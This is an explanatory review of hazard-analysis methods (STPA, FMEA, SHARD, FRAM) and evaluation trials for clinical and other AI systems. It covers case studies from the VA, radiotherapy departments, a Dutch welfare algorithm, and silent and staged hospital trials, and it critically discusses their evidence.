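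Suppose the scan AI's supplier releases an update that misses fewer bleeds but flags 8 scans an hour instead of 4. The model would improve on every measure of missed bleeds, but a bleed it still misses would wait 20 hours instead of 6.7, unless the hospital has a maximum wait. The four-part control structure leaves out the supplier, so the team would have to add it, along with a requirement that it tell the hospital how many more scans an update will flag.

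These changes are closer to standard STPA than they may seem, because Leveson and Thomas already allow losses of any kind and list control algorithms that become inadequate as circumstances change. PHASE is perhaps most useful as a set of reminders for people who know AI but not safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues did not compare it with the standard method, so their study cannot show that it finds more hazards. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper, which provide little evidence of how the alert would fit into a night shift on the ward.

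### Mapping a public algorithm with outsiders

People outside an organisation may notice hazards that insiders overlook, but they first need to know how the system works. Some Dutch cities publish algorithm registers, which list and briefly describe the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of one such city, examines Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not use machine learning.

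The researchers drew a first map from the register and other documents. They then held two three-hour workshops, one with two city employees and the other with two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Each participant had a large printed map to write on and a worksheet with 11 questions. They worked alone for 40 minutes, then compared notes and kept adding to their maps. The researchers combined the six maps and carried out the STPA themselves.

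People added different things depending on their jobs. The city employees filled in the chain of political authority above the program. The civil society staff added complaint channels missing from the register, including the courts and the data protection authority. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of the software.

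One of the resulting scenarios starts with out-of-date personal data, which lead Avola to recommend refusing someone who qualifies. The register includes the reassurance that a caseworker makes the final decision, but a civil society participant pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and the researchers suggest that they may also hesitate to disagree with Avola if they have to justify doing so to quality-control staff. Approving a wrong refusal would then be easier than challenging it.

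Another scenario concerns feedback to the developer. A complaint goes back to the caseworker who handled the case. If staff settle complaints one at a time and nobody looks for patterns, the developer may never learn that a rule is wrong. The register records only that the city completed its risk assessments. The researchers obtained the human-rights assessment, which was supposed to state how the city measured Avola's errors. It said that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

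The maps were more useful for raising questions than for answering them. No caseworker, benefit applicant or developer took part in the study, so the pressure on caseworkers is a plausible guess that someone still has to check by watching them work. The ombudsman's staff contributed least to the maps and doubted that mapping suited their work, which starts from what happened to a person. One of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The ombudsman's case files might be more useful at the next stage, since a record of how a wrong refusal happened and how long it took to correct would help a team judge whether its scenarios are realistic.

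## How well does hazard analysis work?

Analysts can more easily tell whether scenarios are realistic when people already use the system. Thomas, Leveson and others at MIT applied STPA to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose new record system had sent thousands of orders to a queue that nobody watched. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the system's alerts and reminders, which come from about 4,000 rules that people write by hand, without machine learning. A typical rule alerts a doctor that a drug is dangerous for a patient with a particular condition.

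### Four thousand rules and no owner

The analysis identified seven underlying problems.

| Problem | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Feedback is missing, late or unused | Detailed logs of what the rules did disappear after 30 days |
| Staff react to complaints | The technical team learns of a broken rule mainly when a clinician reports it |
| Resources are short | Three or four people manage all the rules |
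| Oversight is weak | Neither the VA nor the supplier does an effective hazard analysis |
| Priorities conflict | A rule that helps hospital wards disrupts cancer treatment |
| No clinician owns the rules | Nobody tracks whether a rule still matches medical guidelines |
| Accidents teach the team little | Investigators do not send it their findings, even when a rule caused the harm |

The conflict between wards and cancer clinics is a good example of a workflow problem. Doctors on the wards often forget to enter the weight used to calculate drug doses, and VA nurses are not allowed to enter it, so a rule copies in the patient's latest measured weight. Cancer specialists want that weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. If the patient is weighed at a family doctor's office, the rule works as intended and changes the weight, and staff then have to review the treatment plan by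 hand.

Many groups at the VA assume that the technical team owns the rules. That team writes and repairs them, but checking whether they help patients is outside its job and beyond its capacity. If each rule needed an hour's review once a year, four people would have to spend 1,000 hours each, more than half their working time. The data would not help much either. Clinicians appear to override about 90% of alerts, but that figure includes messages with only an "OK" button, so nobody knows how many useful warnings they dismiss.

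Many of the scenarios came from interviews with staff who already knew about the problems. In one, a clinician orders a treatment the clinic cannot provide, and the system accepts the order without warning that the order has no valid recipient. VA inspectors had described a very similar hazard three years earlier. The analysis therefore found real hazards, but a good interviewer without STPA might have found some of them too. STPA probably helped analysts most in spotting that an owner was missing, because it requires them to ask who is responsible for each action and what information that person receives.

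Thomas and colleagues argue that hospitals need hazard analysis because they now find most faults by chance. They cite a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in the previous year. Faults were found during a patient's care (83%) or in a routine test (31%), and these figures evidently overlap. The MIT team recommends giving the rules a formal owner, hiring enough staff and requiring a hazard analysis before use. The report does not cover how the VA responded, so readers cannot tell from it whether these measures reduced harm.

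### Google's hundreds of scenarios

Google gives a more favourable account of the effort involved. In the USENIX article about its quota outage, Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that engineers applied STPA to some of the company's most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios. Each analysis took a matter of engineer-weeks. Some fixes were quick patches, and others went into the normal engineering plan.

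The article does not say how many scenarios were found per system or estimate how many would have led to an outage. It uses the quota program to illustrate how easily STPA finds a problem. The engineers asked what would happen if the usage figure was too low, and the answer was the outage Google had in 2021. But that question is easy to think of for anyone who already knows about the outage.

A stronger test would be to have engineers apply STPA to the original design of an old system without telling them its history, then compare their scenarios with the outages that followed. Google describes STPA as a way to discover "unknown unknowns", and this test would show how many it discovers.

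### What radiotherapy departments found

Radiotherapy departments have published dozens of hazard analyses, because an error can give a patient a harmful dose of radiation. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 of them. About three-quarters used FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), and only six used STPA.

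In FMEA, a team lists the steps of a process and the ways each step can fail. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a ranking:

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

The product can hide important differences between failures. A rare failure that could kill a patient might score 2 × 10 × 6 = 120, and a frequent but mild failure that is easier to detect might score 10 × 4 × 3 = 120. Among 26 studies that used a cut-off for this number, the most common was 100, which would include both failures, and the next most common was 125, which would exclude both. Eleven of the 26 also set a separate threshold for severity, which reduces the problem.

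The remedies often gave the same staff more work. About 62% of the studies recommended new or changed procedures, 54% checks and 44% training. Very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of an error, and none discussed dropping a check aimed at a low-ranked failure. Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest that adding a check is quicker than redesigning a process, and that a hospital often cannot change the supplier's software. But staff with more checks to do have less time for each one, so a long list of remedies can create a new hazard.

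STPA does not necessarily avoid this. *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of STPA at a Boston hospital that was introducing Ethos, an AI-driven system that makes a new treatment plan from a scan taken during the session. The team listed 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe. It judged that existing checks might not detect 239 of these.

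The most common causes on the team's list were distraction, rushing and lack of training. These are close to the isolated factors that Leveson and Thomas warn against, because "rushing" does not explain why someone rushed. The most common remedies were trained staff and oversight by a physicist. The hospital also added a team meeting before each treatment and a second physicist's review afterwards. Foote and colleagues write that unsafe actions still occurred but staff were more aware of the weak points. They could not measure the effect on errors because they were changing the workflow and the analysis at the same time.

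### A complete list?

In Boston, Foote and colleagues used STPA and saw no unsafe control action missing from their list in more than 600 treatment sessions. A German team led by Wegener had used FMEA on Ethos and found after a year that its original analysis had missed several failures. Comparing these results is unfair to FMEA. Foote and colleagues continued their analysis through the first year of treatment and used what they learned, so their list was partly a record of events. The German team checked its original predictions against a year of safety reports.

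The list's 496 entries are also worded so broadly that few mistakes could fall outside it, since almost any mistake is an action that someone omitted, did wrongly or did at the wrong time. Even if the result is taken at face value, finding no unlisted mistakes in 600 sessions is statistically compatible with a rate of one in every 200 sessions.

An Australian study, *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the effort involved. It examined a machine that follows a tumour's movement and adjusts the radiation beam during treatment. The team identified 21 control actions, 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios. The hospital's staff then rated how interesting each scenario was, based on whether it was new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. The team pursued 61 scenarios and classed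 440 as uninteresting, many because the hospital already had a safeguard.

In one of the 61 scenarios the team considered worth pursuing, the person treating the patient does not know that the default tracking settings need adjusting for each patient. The machine may then track the tumour poorly or keep pausing the beam. The team planned to test how much the settings matter, write a quick guide and choose one place to record each patient's settings. Of the 61 scenarios, 34 were in parts of the workflow not directly connected to the tracking system, so an analysis of only the new technology would have missed them.

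The researchers estimate that an experienced team would need 200–250 hours for a similar analysis. That is about 20–25 minutes per scenario, or roughly four hours for each scenario the hospital pursued. Their own analysis took longer because they were still learning the method and the software.

### What each method looks for

The choice of method affects where a team looks for hazards. HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study) is a brainstorming technique from the 1960s in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a process. SHARD adapts it to computer systems, with the team considering what would happen if a message was omitted, sent when it should not be, early, late or wrong. Some investigators use FRAM after accidents, but teams can also use it to examine a design in advance.

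The table applies each method to the invented hospital whose AI moved some head scans to the front of the queue, which made a scan with a missed bleed wait longer. The last column is a prediction based on how the methods work, not a test result.

| Method | What the team examines | What it would probably find in the scan queue |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How each step can fail | The AI misses a bleed, or a flag disappears at night. The longer wait is easy to overlook because no step has failed |
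| HAZOP or SHARD | How each step or message can depart from the plan | A radiologist's report is late. Someone still has to ask which scans the AI delays |
| STPA | When each controller's action would be unsafe | Nobody watches the oldest scan, and the manager receives only averages |
| FRAM | How ordinary variations in the work could combine | Many flags and a thinly staffed night together make the wait much longer |

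A skilled FMEA team could also find the longer wait if it treated "reads the scan in time" as a step that can fail. Each method makes a team more likely to ask some questions, but the team can still ask others.

Few studies compare hazard analysis methods directly. In 2016, Pawlicki and colleagues, including Leveson, applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, a precise form of radiotherapy. According to a review by Hindmarsh and colleagues, FMEA produced 132 failure modes, 8 of them above the team's cut-off, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios. One failure mode can have several causes, and STPA counts each cause as a scenario, so the larger number does not mean that STPA found more hazards. Foote and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the two methods should not be expected to agree, and that STPA suits new systems whose failures nobody knows yet.

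In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. They applied SHARD to technical and procedural problems and STPA to interactions between people and the robot. Many hazards came from bad timing, acting too soon or misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. Because they applied the methods to different kinds of problems, their results cannot show which would have found more hazards. SHARD also covers "early" and "late" events, so it could have found at least some of the timing problems.

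None of the 62 radiotherapy analyses used FRAM, so the review offers no evidence about how it compares with other methods. FMEA is easier to learn than STPA but requires detailed knowledge of every step. STPA can start from a less detailed description of the system, but it is hard to learn and produces a long list of scenarios. Nobody can say which of the two takes less time without a record of the hours each took on the same system.

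### A safety case that starts from the clinic

A hospital can also build on the safety work that an AI's supplier has done. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) tried this with Paige Prostate, an AI that examines images of prostate biopsies. Regulators had already approved it for use in the UK, and the researchers wanted to know what new hazards might arise when a hospital used it with its own computers and staff.

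The team first mapped the workflow at a National Health Service (NHS) hospital. The laboratory scans each biopsy slide, and the AI analyses the image. A pathologist can press a button to see whether the AI suspects cancer, where it is and how aggressive it looks. The pathologist then makes the diagnosis. The team applied SHARD's guide words to this workflow and found eight hazards. It rated each for probability and severity, and compared the results with the list the supplier had made during development.

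The hospital had introduced one hazard itself. To keep patients' identities from the AI, its software removed them before sending the images and then had to match each result to a patient. A matching mistake could show a pathologist the wrong patient's result, so the hospital's system creates a unique link for each patient. Testing the AI alone would not have revealed this hazard, because the matching step existed only at the hospital.

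The last step was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The main claim was that the hospital had sufficient controls for the risks of using the AI. Smaller claims supported it, for example that the unique links control the risk of mismatched results. This format lets critics challenge one claim and ask for the evidence behind it.

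The weakest claims rely on the pathologist's judgment. Seven of the eight hazards are wrong or disputed AI outputs, and the eighth is a late output. For each of the seven, the listed controls include telling the pathologist to make the final decision. But people often follow wrong advice, and the researchers had an example from an earlier study. The AI correctly flagged a slide as cancerous but marked a harmless spot on it, and a pathologist who had correctly diagnosed cancer then changed the diagnosis to benign.

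Paige has since added a map that highlights all the suspicious tissue, and Jia and colleagues now rate the severity of this hazard as negligible. They say the rating would have to change if pathologists searched the rest of the slide less carefully. An STPA team would probably have listed a pathologist signing off a slide without fully examining it from the start. Two of the seven authors work for Paige, and the team judged every risk acceptable. An independent reviewer could usefully ask how often pathologists catch the AI's errors in practice.

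### When the remedy creates a hazard

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to a doctor using a diagnostic AI and found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. From these they derived six guidelines, such as explaining the AI's output clearly, showing how reliable it is and encouraging doctors to think before accepting it.

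The analysis assumes from the start that automation bias is a hazard, so it cannot be credited with discovering that danger. STPA would normally treat over-reliance as a cause of an unsafe action, such as accepting a wrong diagnosis, rather than as a hazard. The researchers also left out the AI's own faults, the equipment and the later steps of treatment, which made the analysis manageable but meant it could not find hazards like the lost flag or the unread scan.

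One of their proposed safeguards shows why remedies need their own analysis. The software would explain each diagnosis in several ways and warn the doctor if the explanations disagreed. For example, two methods might each highlight the part of a skin image that most influenced the AI. The researchers scored the overlap between the highlighted areas from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match) and treated 0.4 or less as low agreement.

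On 40 test images, the average overlap was only 0.13, with a variance of 0.01, so at least four images in five must fall below 0.4. A warning based on this score would therefore appear for most patients, and doctors would soon learn to dismiss it. The researchers' example of a worrying case scored 0.363, well above average. They have not yet tested the design with clinicians and acknowledge that extra indicators could increase a doctor's mental workload.

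### Hazards found and harms prevented

These studies all count hazards, scenarios or recommendations. None measures how many people the analysis protected, partly because serious harms are rare. Suppose an error harms a patient in one of every 1,000 treatment sessions, and a hazard analysis halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 47,000 sessions with the analysis and as many without it. The Boston hospital had treated just over 600. Near misses are more common, so a smaller study could count those instead, as long as staff reported them equally well before and after the analysis.

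The number of hazards also depends heavily on how the team draws the system. Wong and Pawlicki found 119 unsafe control actions for Ethos in 2022, and Foote and colleagues found 496. A third analysis, which covered only decisions during treatment, found 18. Two analyses of another machine, Halcyon, found 144 and 110, and Pawlicki worked on both. None of these numbers is wrong, but a longer list may only mean that the team split the work into smaller steps.

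FMEA has the same problem. The review includes a study of three cancer centres in Brazil that used the same method and cut-off. One centre classed 22 of its 135 failure modes as high-risk, while another classed 110 of 146. Some of this may reflect real differences between the centres. (The review's figure for the third centre, 115 high-risk failures out of 104, must be a mistake.)

A hospital can have two teams work separately to estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so if the teams search independently, it has probably found about half of all the hazards. That puts the total at about 100, and since the teams have found 80 between them, they have missed about 20. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to notice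 the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones.

Advocates of STPA produced much of the evidence about it. Pawlicki or Wong led four of the six STPA studies in the radiotherapy review, and Thomas co-wrote a fifth. The people who know a method best naturally publish the first studies of it, and they are probably better at using it than a typical hospital team would be. Three of the six studies included no recommended repairs, so readers cannot tell whether those analyses would have changed anything, even if they accept every hazard.

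### Ranking without probabilities

A hospital with 595 scenarios has to decide which to deal with first, but STPA does not consider how likely or severe each one is, which Hindmarsh and colleagues regard as a limitation. Severity is easier to add, because each unsafe control action is already linked to a hazard and a loss. Likelihood is harder, and critics can fairly say that a method without it may lead staff to spend time on unlikely dangers.

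Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that there may be better ways than probabilities to understand and communicate risk. Analysts can calculate probabilities only for events whose rates they know or can estimate, so they tend to leave out design errors, wrong software requirements and bad management decisions. The final number then looks more complete than it is. Nobody could have estimated the probability that TUI's new software would count women as children, because nobody had thought of that error before it happened.

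This reply is convincing for design errors, which are either present or not, but less so for events that happen every day. A hospital can measure how often its AI misses a bleed, how many scans arrive at night and how long they wait, and ignoring those figures would make the ranking worse. However, the scores in FMEA and the prostate safety case are mostly expert judgments, so they don't provide real probabilities either.

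Methods for setting priorities without probabilities have weaknesses too. The Australian hospital based its ratings of interest partly on recent experience with the machine, so a danger that had not yet caused trouble could rank too low. The Boston team gave priority to errors that existing checks might miss, which assumes that the other checks work. A sensible compromise is to start with the scenarios that could cause the worst losses, fix any that have cheap remedies, however unlikely they are, and measure how often the others occur before paying for expensive repairs.

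### Letting an AI write the first draft

Language models could make these analyses faster. Unsafe control actions have a fixed form, so a model can fill in a table of them within minutes. The Australian team spent the most time writing scenarios and drawing the control structure.

Engineers may edit a model's draft instead of looking for hazards it leaves out. In experiments, an early route suggestion influenced pilots and dispatchers. A long, tidy list of hazards could influence a safety team in the same way, although those experiments did not involve hazard analysis. The list would also be weakest on local facts. A model that had read only the VA's manuals would probably not know that several groups each thought someone else was responsible for the rules.

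Using several models would help less than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. It is safer for the team to watch the work, interview staff and write its own list of hazards first. The model can then produce a second list without seeing the team's, and the engineers can examine every hazard that appears on only one list.

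## What can trials of people and AI together reveal?

Some hazards on such a list depend on what people will do, which engineers can learn only by watching people work with the system. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) warns that many military systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether people do so. Testers also often ignore cases where a person overrules a machine that was right. Medicine has a similar gap. HealthDay (2026) reports that a search for trials of the 1,357 AI medical devices that US regulators had authorised found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three.

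Trials differ in how closely they resemble real work and in how much harm an error could do. The safest kind needs only a few experienced people and a scenario in which something goes wrong.

### Imagined incidents

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) tested a proposed air traffic system called free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of other aircraft themselves. Controllers would watch and take over only when something went wrong. The proposal relied on satellite navigation and automatic alerts, not machine learning, but many users of AI products now have the same role as these controllers.

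The researchers brought together four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who prepared by reading invented pages from future handbooks. The group then looked at a drawing of a radar screen showing two crossing streams of traffic. The crew of one aircraft reported starting to climb, and then the aircraft's radio and altitude reporting failed. The group could not agree on where it would go. Someone suggested asking the airline, which might be able to tell from engine data whether the aircraft was climbing, but another participant objected that this would take a lot of coordination.

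Every way of stepping in had a drawback:

- If the controllers took charge of all the incoming aircraft at once, it would be "a mad scramble".
- If every pilot had to announce each manoeuvre, a busy controller would receive too many messages.
- If the controllers took charge of only the nearest aircraft, they might steer them into the path of others that were still choosing their own routes.
- A general warning would be of little use, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

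One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything at all. Dekker and Woods conclude that the job was a trap, since stepping in early would disrupt many flights with little justification and waiting for better evidence would leave too little time to act. An automatic alarm would not help, because designers would have to set it to go off either too early to mean much or too late to be useful. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine show when it is having increasing difficulty, so that the controller can investigate before having to take over.

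An exercise like this can reveal that nobody has the authority to act, that the necessary information is scattered, or that a duty is impossible to carry out. It cannot show how often the problem would occur or how quickly people would respond. Dekker and Woods set no time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many possibilities as it could.

The exercise was part of a larger project. In *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996) describe three such methods, which they used with 40 controllers, dispatchers, pilots and traffic managers. Participants can discuss a scenario in an interview, act it out on a game board, or read a formal report of an imaginary accident and explain how to prevent it. The accident report is easy to adapt. TUI's software passed its acceptance tests because no test scenario covered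 titles. Check-in staff might have thought of titles if they had read a report about a plane whose weight was miscalculated.

### Wrong advice on purpose

A simulation shows what people do, which may differ from what they say they would do. Researchers at Ohio State University have developed a form of simulation called joint activity testing. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes how testers measure the performance of people and machine together as the challenge increases, then plot the results on a graph. A steep drop indicates that the pair copes with routine cases but collapses on hard ones, a weakness the paper calls brittleness.

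The researchers describe their main hospital experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good performance meant high concern for patients who were facing an emergency and low concern for the others. The researchers compared four conditions:

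1. No AI.
2. A percentage from the AI, predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.
3. A display of the patient's vital signs on which the AI highlighted relevant data.
4. Both the prediction and the highlights.

With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53–67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96–120% worse.

These percentages are relative to how well people working without AI distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose they rated emergencies 8 on average and other cases 4. A result 100% worse would mean that misleading advice moved a rating by the whole 4-point gap, so an emergency would get a 4, the same as the average for other cases.

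Testing the nurses and the AI separately would not have predicted this. The two seemed to complement each other, because the AI struggled with some cases that people found easy on their own. When a misleading prediction accompanied one of those easy cases, people consistently got it wrong. Adding highlights to a prediction made no significant difference, and highlights alone affected people in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly.

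An average improvement can hide the cases in which a tool does harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 predictions improved performance by about 60%, and the other 5 worsened it by about 108%. The average would still be an improvement of about 52% (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108), and a hospital that saw only that figure would think the tool was excellent.

The experiment's main weakness is that nearly all the participants were students. The researchers write that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. Twelve nurses are too few to settle whether experience helps. The participants also rated patients instead of treating them, so the results do not show whether a colleague or a later alarm would have caught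 the error.

### Running the AI in silence

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases but the people doing the work do not see its output. This tests the model and its data connections under real conditions without affecting anyone's care.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a silent trial they ran at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it flagged all 523 kidney scans.

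The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the problem on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. A second silent trial, with new patients and a retrained model, gave an AUC of 0.91.

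A fault like this lies in the connection between the hospital's images and the model, so a test on the original data could not reveal it. A silent trial is also the best time to measure accuracy. Once staff respond to alerts, a correct warning can look like a false alarm because treatment prevented the predicted deterioration.

But a silent trial cannot show what people will do with the output. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, such a trial can test speed, reliability and accuracy but cannot directly establish that an AI reduces pathologists' workload. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial that hid the AI's results from radiologists. This eliminated the risk of automation bias, but it also meant the trial could not measure how much of that bias the AI would cause.

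A silent trial also cannot reveal a hazard that arises only when the AI changes the order of work. In the invented hospital with the scan queue, radiologists would continue to read scans in order of arrival, so a scan with a missed bleed would wait no longer than usual. The effect of a model depends heavily on whether it reorders the queue. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which AIs that reordered the queue cut the time to a report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for those that only displayed a notification. The hospital could still count how many scans the AI would have flagged each hour and calculate the extra wait for the others.

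Testers can also give the AI difficult inputs during a silent trial, because no patient depends on the output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for such tests before staff start using the results, for example with images badly distorted by metal implants. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in health care. A buyer who hears that a product passed one should therefore ask how long it lasted and whether it included nights and weekends.

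### Releasing the AI in stages

In a staged release, a few people start using the AI while the organisation watches what happens. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) sets out a plan for a 605-bed US hospital that was introducing Epic's deterioration model.

The hospital first checked the model on 6,232 stays. The supplier's test had counted predictions made shortly before an emergency, when staff would have had little time to respond. The hospital counted only predictions made 6 to 18 hours ahead, and found an AUC of 0.70, with about one alert in five correct. It decided to include the one-in-five figure in the alerts. It also decided not to display exact scores, because a higher score among the flagged patients might not mean a higher risk.

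Doctors on all six general wards would receive the alerts first. Nurses would join one ward at a time, so that each ward could train together and the researchers could measure the effect of including nurses. Besides deaths and transfers to intensive care, the researchers planned to record who responded to each alert, what they did and how long it took. If the results were disappointing, these records could show where the response had failed.

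Early users can also reveal that a design does not suit the work. Healthcare Finance News reports that the team changed what the model predicted because the original alerts arrived when patients were already deteriorating, which the team did not find very helpful. The study that found fewer emergencies among patients near the alert threshold came from this programme.

A staged release needs a stopping rule, a condition under which the organisation will switch the AI off. Managers should write it before the launch, because people who have worked on a project for months can usually find a reason to continue. A hazard should trigger the rule before any loss occurs. For the scan queue, "stop if a scan waits more than four hours and nobody has called for help" would take effect before any patient was injured. Managers also have to specify in the rule how staff will work without the AI.

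Asking users whether the AI helps is not enough, because they can misjudge it. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. A release of a few weeks is also too short to reveal slow changes, such as loss of skill or growing impatience with false alarms.

### Following the work to the end

Some recent trials measured what happened after the AI produced its output. In a large British trial, five NHS trusts used AI to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue, switching the prioritisation on and off on randomly chosen days. Prioritisation did not get patients a CT scan any sooner. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that it did cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34.

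Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even if all 13 hours saved had carried through to diagnosis, they would have shortened a 46-day wait by only about half a day. The AI would have looked successful in a trial that stopped at the radiologist's report. The lead investigator, Nick Woznitza, said the delay lay in "everything that happens next", such as telling the patient and finding a clinic appointment.

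The trial also showed that somebody would have to review the X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports 28,261 such X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. At two minutes each, reviewing all 28,261 would take about 940 hours.

In Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the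 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged that the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Finding out why clinicians don't follow good advice would therefore probably help more than improving the model.

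The AI group wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Care may not have improved as much, because the AI responds to what clinicians write, and they can get a favorable response by writing more.

Other trials have found large benefits. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* describes a year-long trial of a warning system called CONCERN, covering 60,893 stays on 74 hospital units. According to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system calculates a risk score every hour from signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, such as extra checks, and shows it to the whole care team. The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system. Without it, a nurse's worry may reach a doctor late or not at all, so the improvement may come as much from better communication as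 from prediction. A count of deaths cannot show how much each contributed.

### Why a quiet pilot proves little

Even a trial that follows the whole process can miss a rare hazard. The Kenyan trial recorded 31 deaths and hospital admissions among the patients it analysed, 14 with the AI and 17 without. With so few events, the AI could have reduced the odds of one by as much as 70% or almost doubled them.

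Most pilots are much smaller and record no serious harm at all. If the true rate of a harmful event is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Cases without a harmful event | Highest plausible rate |
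|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a pilot with 300 cases finds no harm, the true rate of harm could therefore still be as high as about 1%. In a hospital that handles 20,000 such cases a year, that would be 200 harmful events annually. The pilot is even weaker evidence about unusual conditions. If only 15 of the 300 cases fell on weekend nights, the rate on those nights could be as high as 18%.

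A pilot also contains few of the AI errors that would test the rest of the workflow. If one head scan in ten shows a bleed and the AI misses 6% of bleeds, 300 scans will include about two missed bleeds. Testers therefore have to plant errors, and they should do so when the workflow is under strain:

- **Peak load:** a reviewer who catches errors at ten cases an hour may not do so at twenty, and software that responds quickly to one tester may slow down when everyone uses it.
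- **Handovers:** at Citigroup, the desk that received the alerts about the mistaken order had taken over only minutes before.
- **Weekends and holidays:** TUI's corrections lapsed over a weekend, and NATS's specialist was at home on a bank holiday.
- **System down:** staff have to sort urgent cases without the AI, and when it returns it may send hours of alerts at once.

Testing the four problems together is better than testing each separately, because a team that can handle each one on its own may not cope when they coincide, as they might during a busy handover on a Saturday night.

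### Are simulations and planted errors fair?

People may behave differently in a simulation. Staff may check more carefully than usual because someone is watching, or less carefully because no patient is at risk. But Dekker and Woods argue that a test doesn't need to look realistic if it presents the real difficulties to people with real expertise. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that an evaluation can predict success in practice only if people respond to the tool, which even a crude simulation requires them to do.

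These replies justify running simulations, but they do not make the percentages accurate. Simulations are more reliable for comparisons, such as testing two versions of a screen with the same staff, because the staff's unusual behaviour affects both versions. Testers can also compare simple measures, such as how quickly nurses answer alerts, with records of live work. If nurses answer within two minutes in the simulation but take twenty on the wards, a good result in the simulation is weak evidence of what will happen on the wards.

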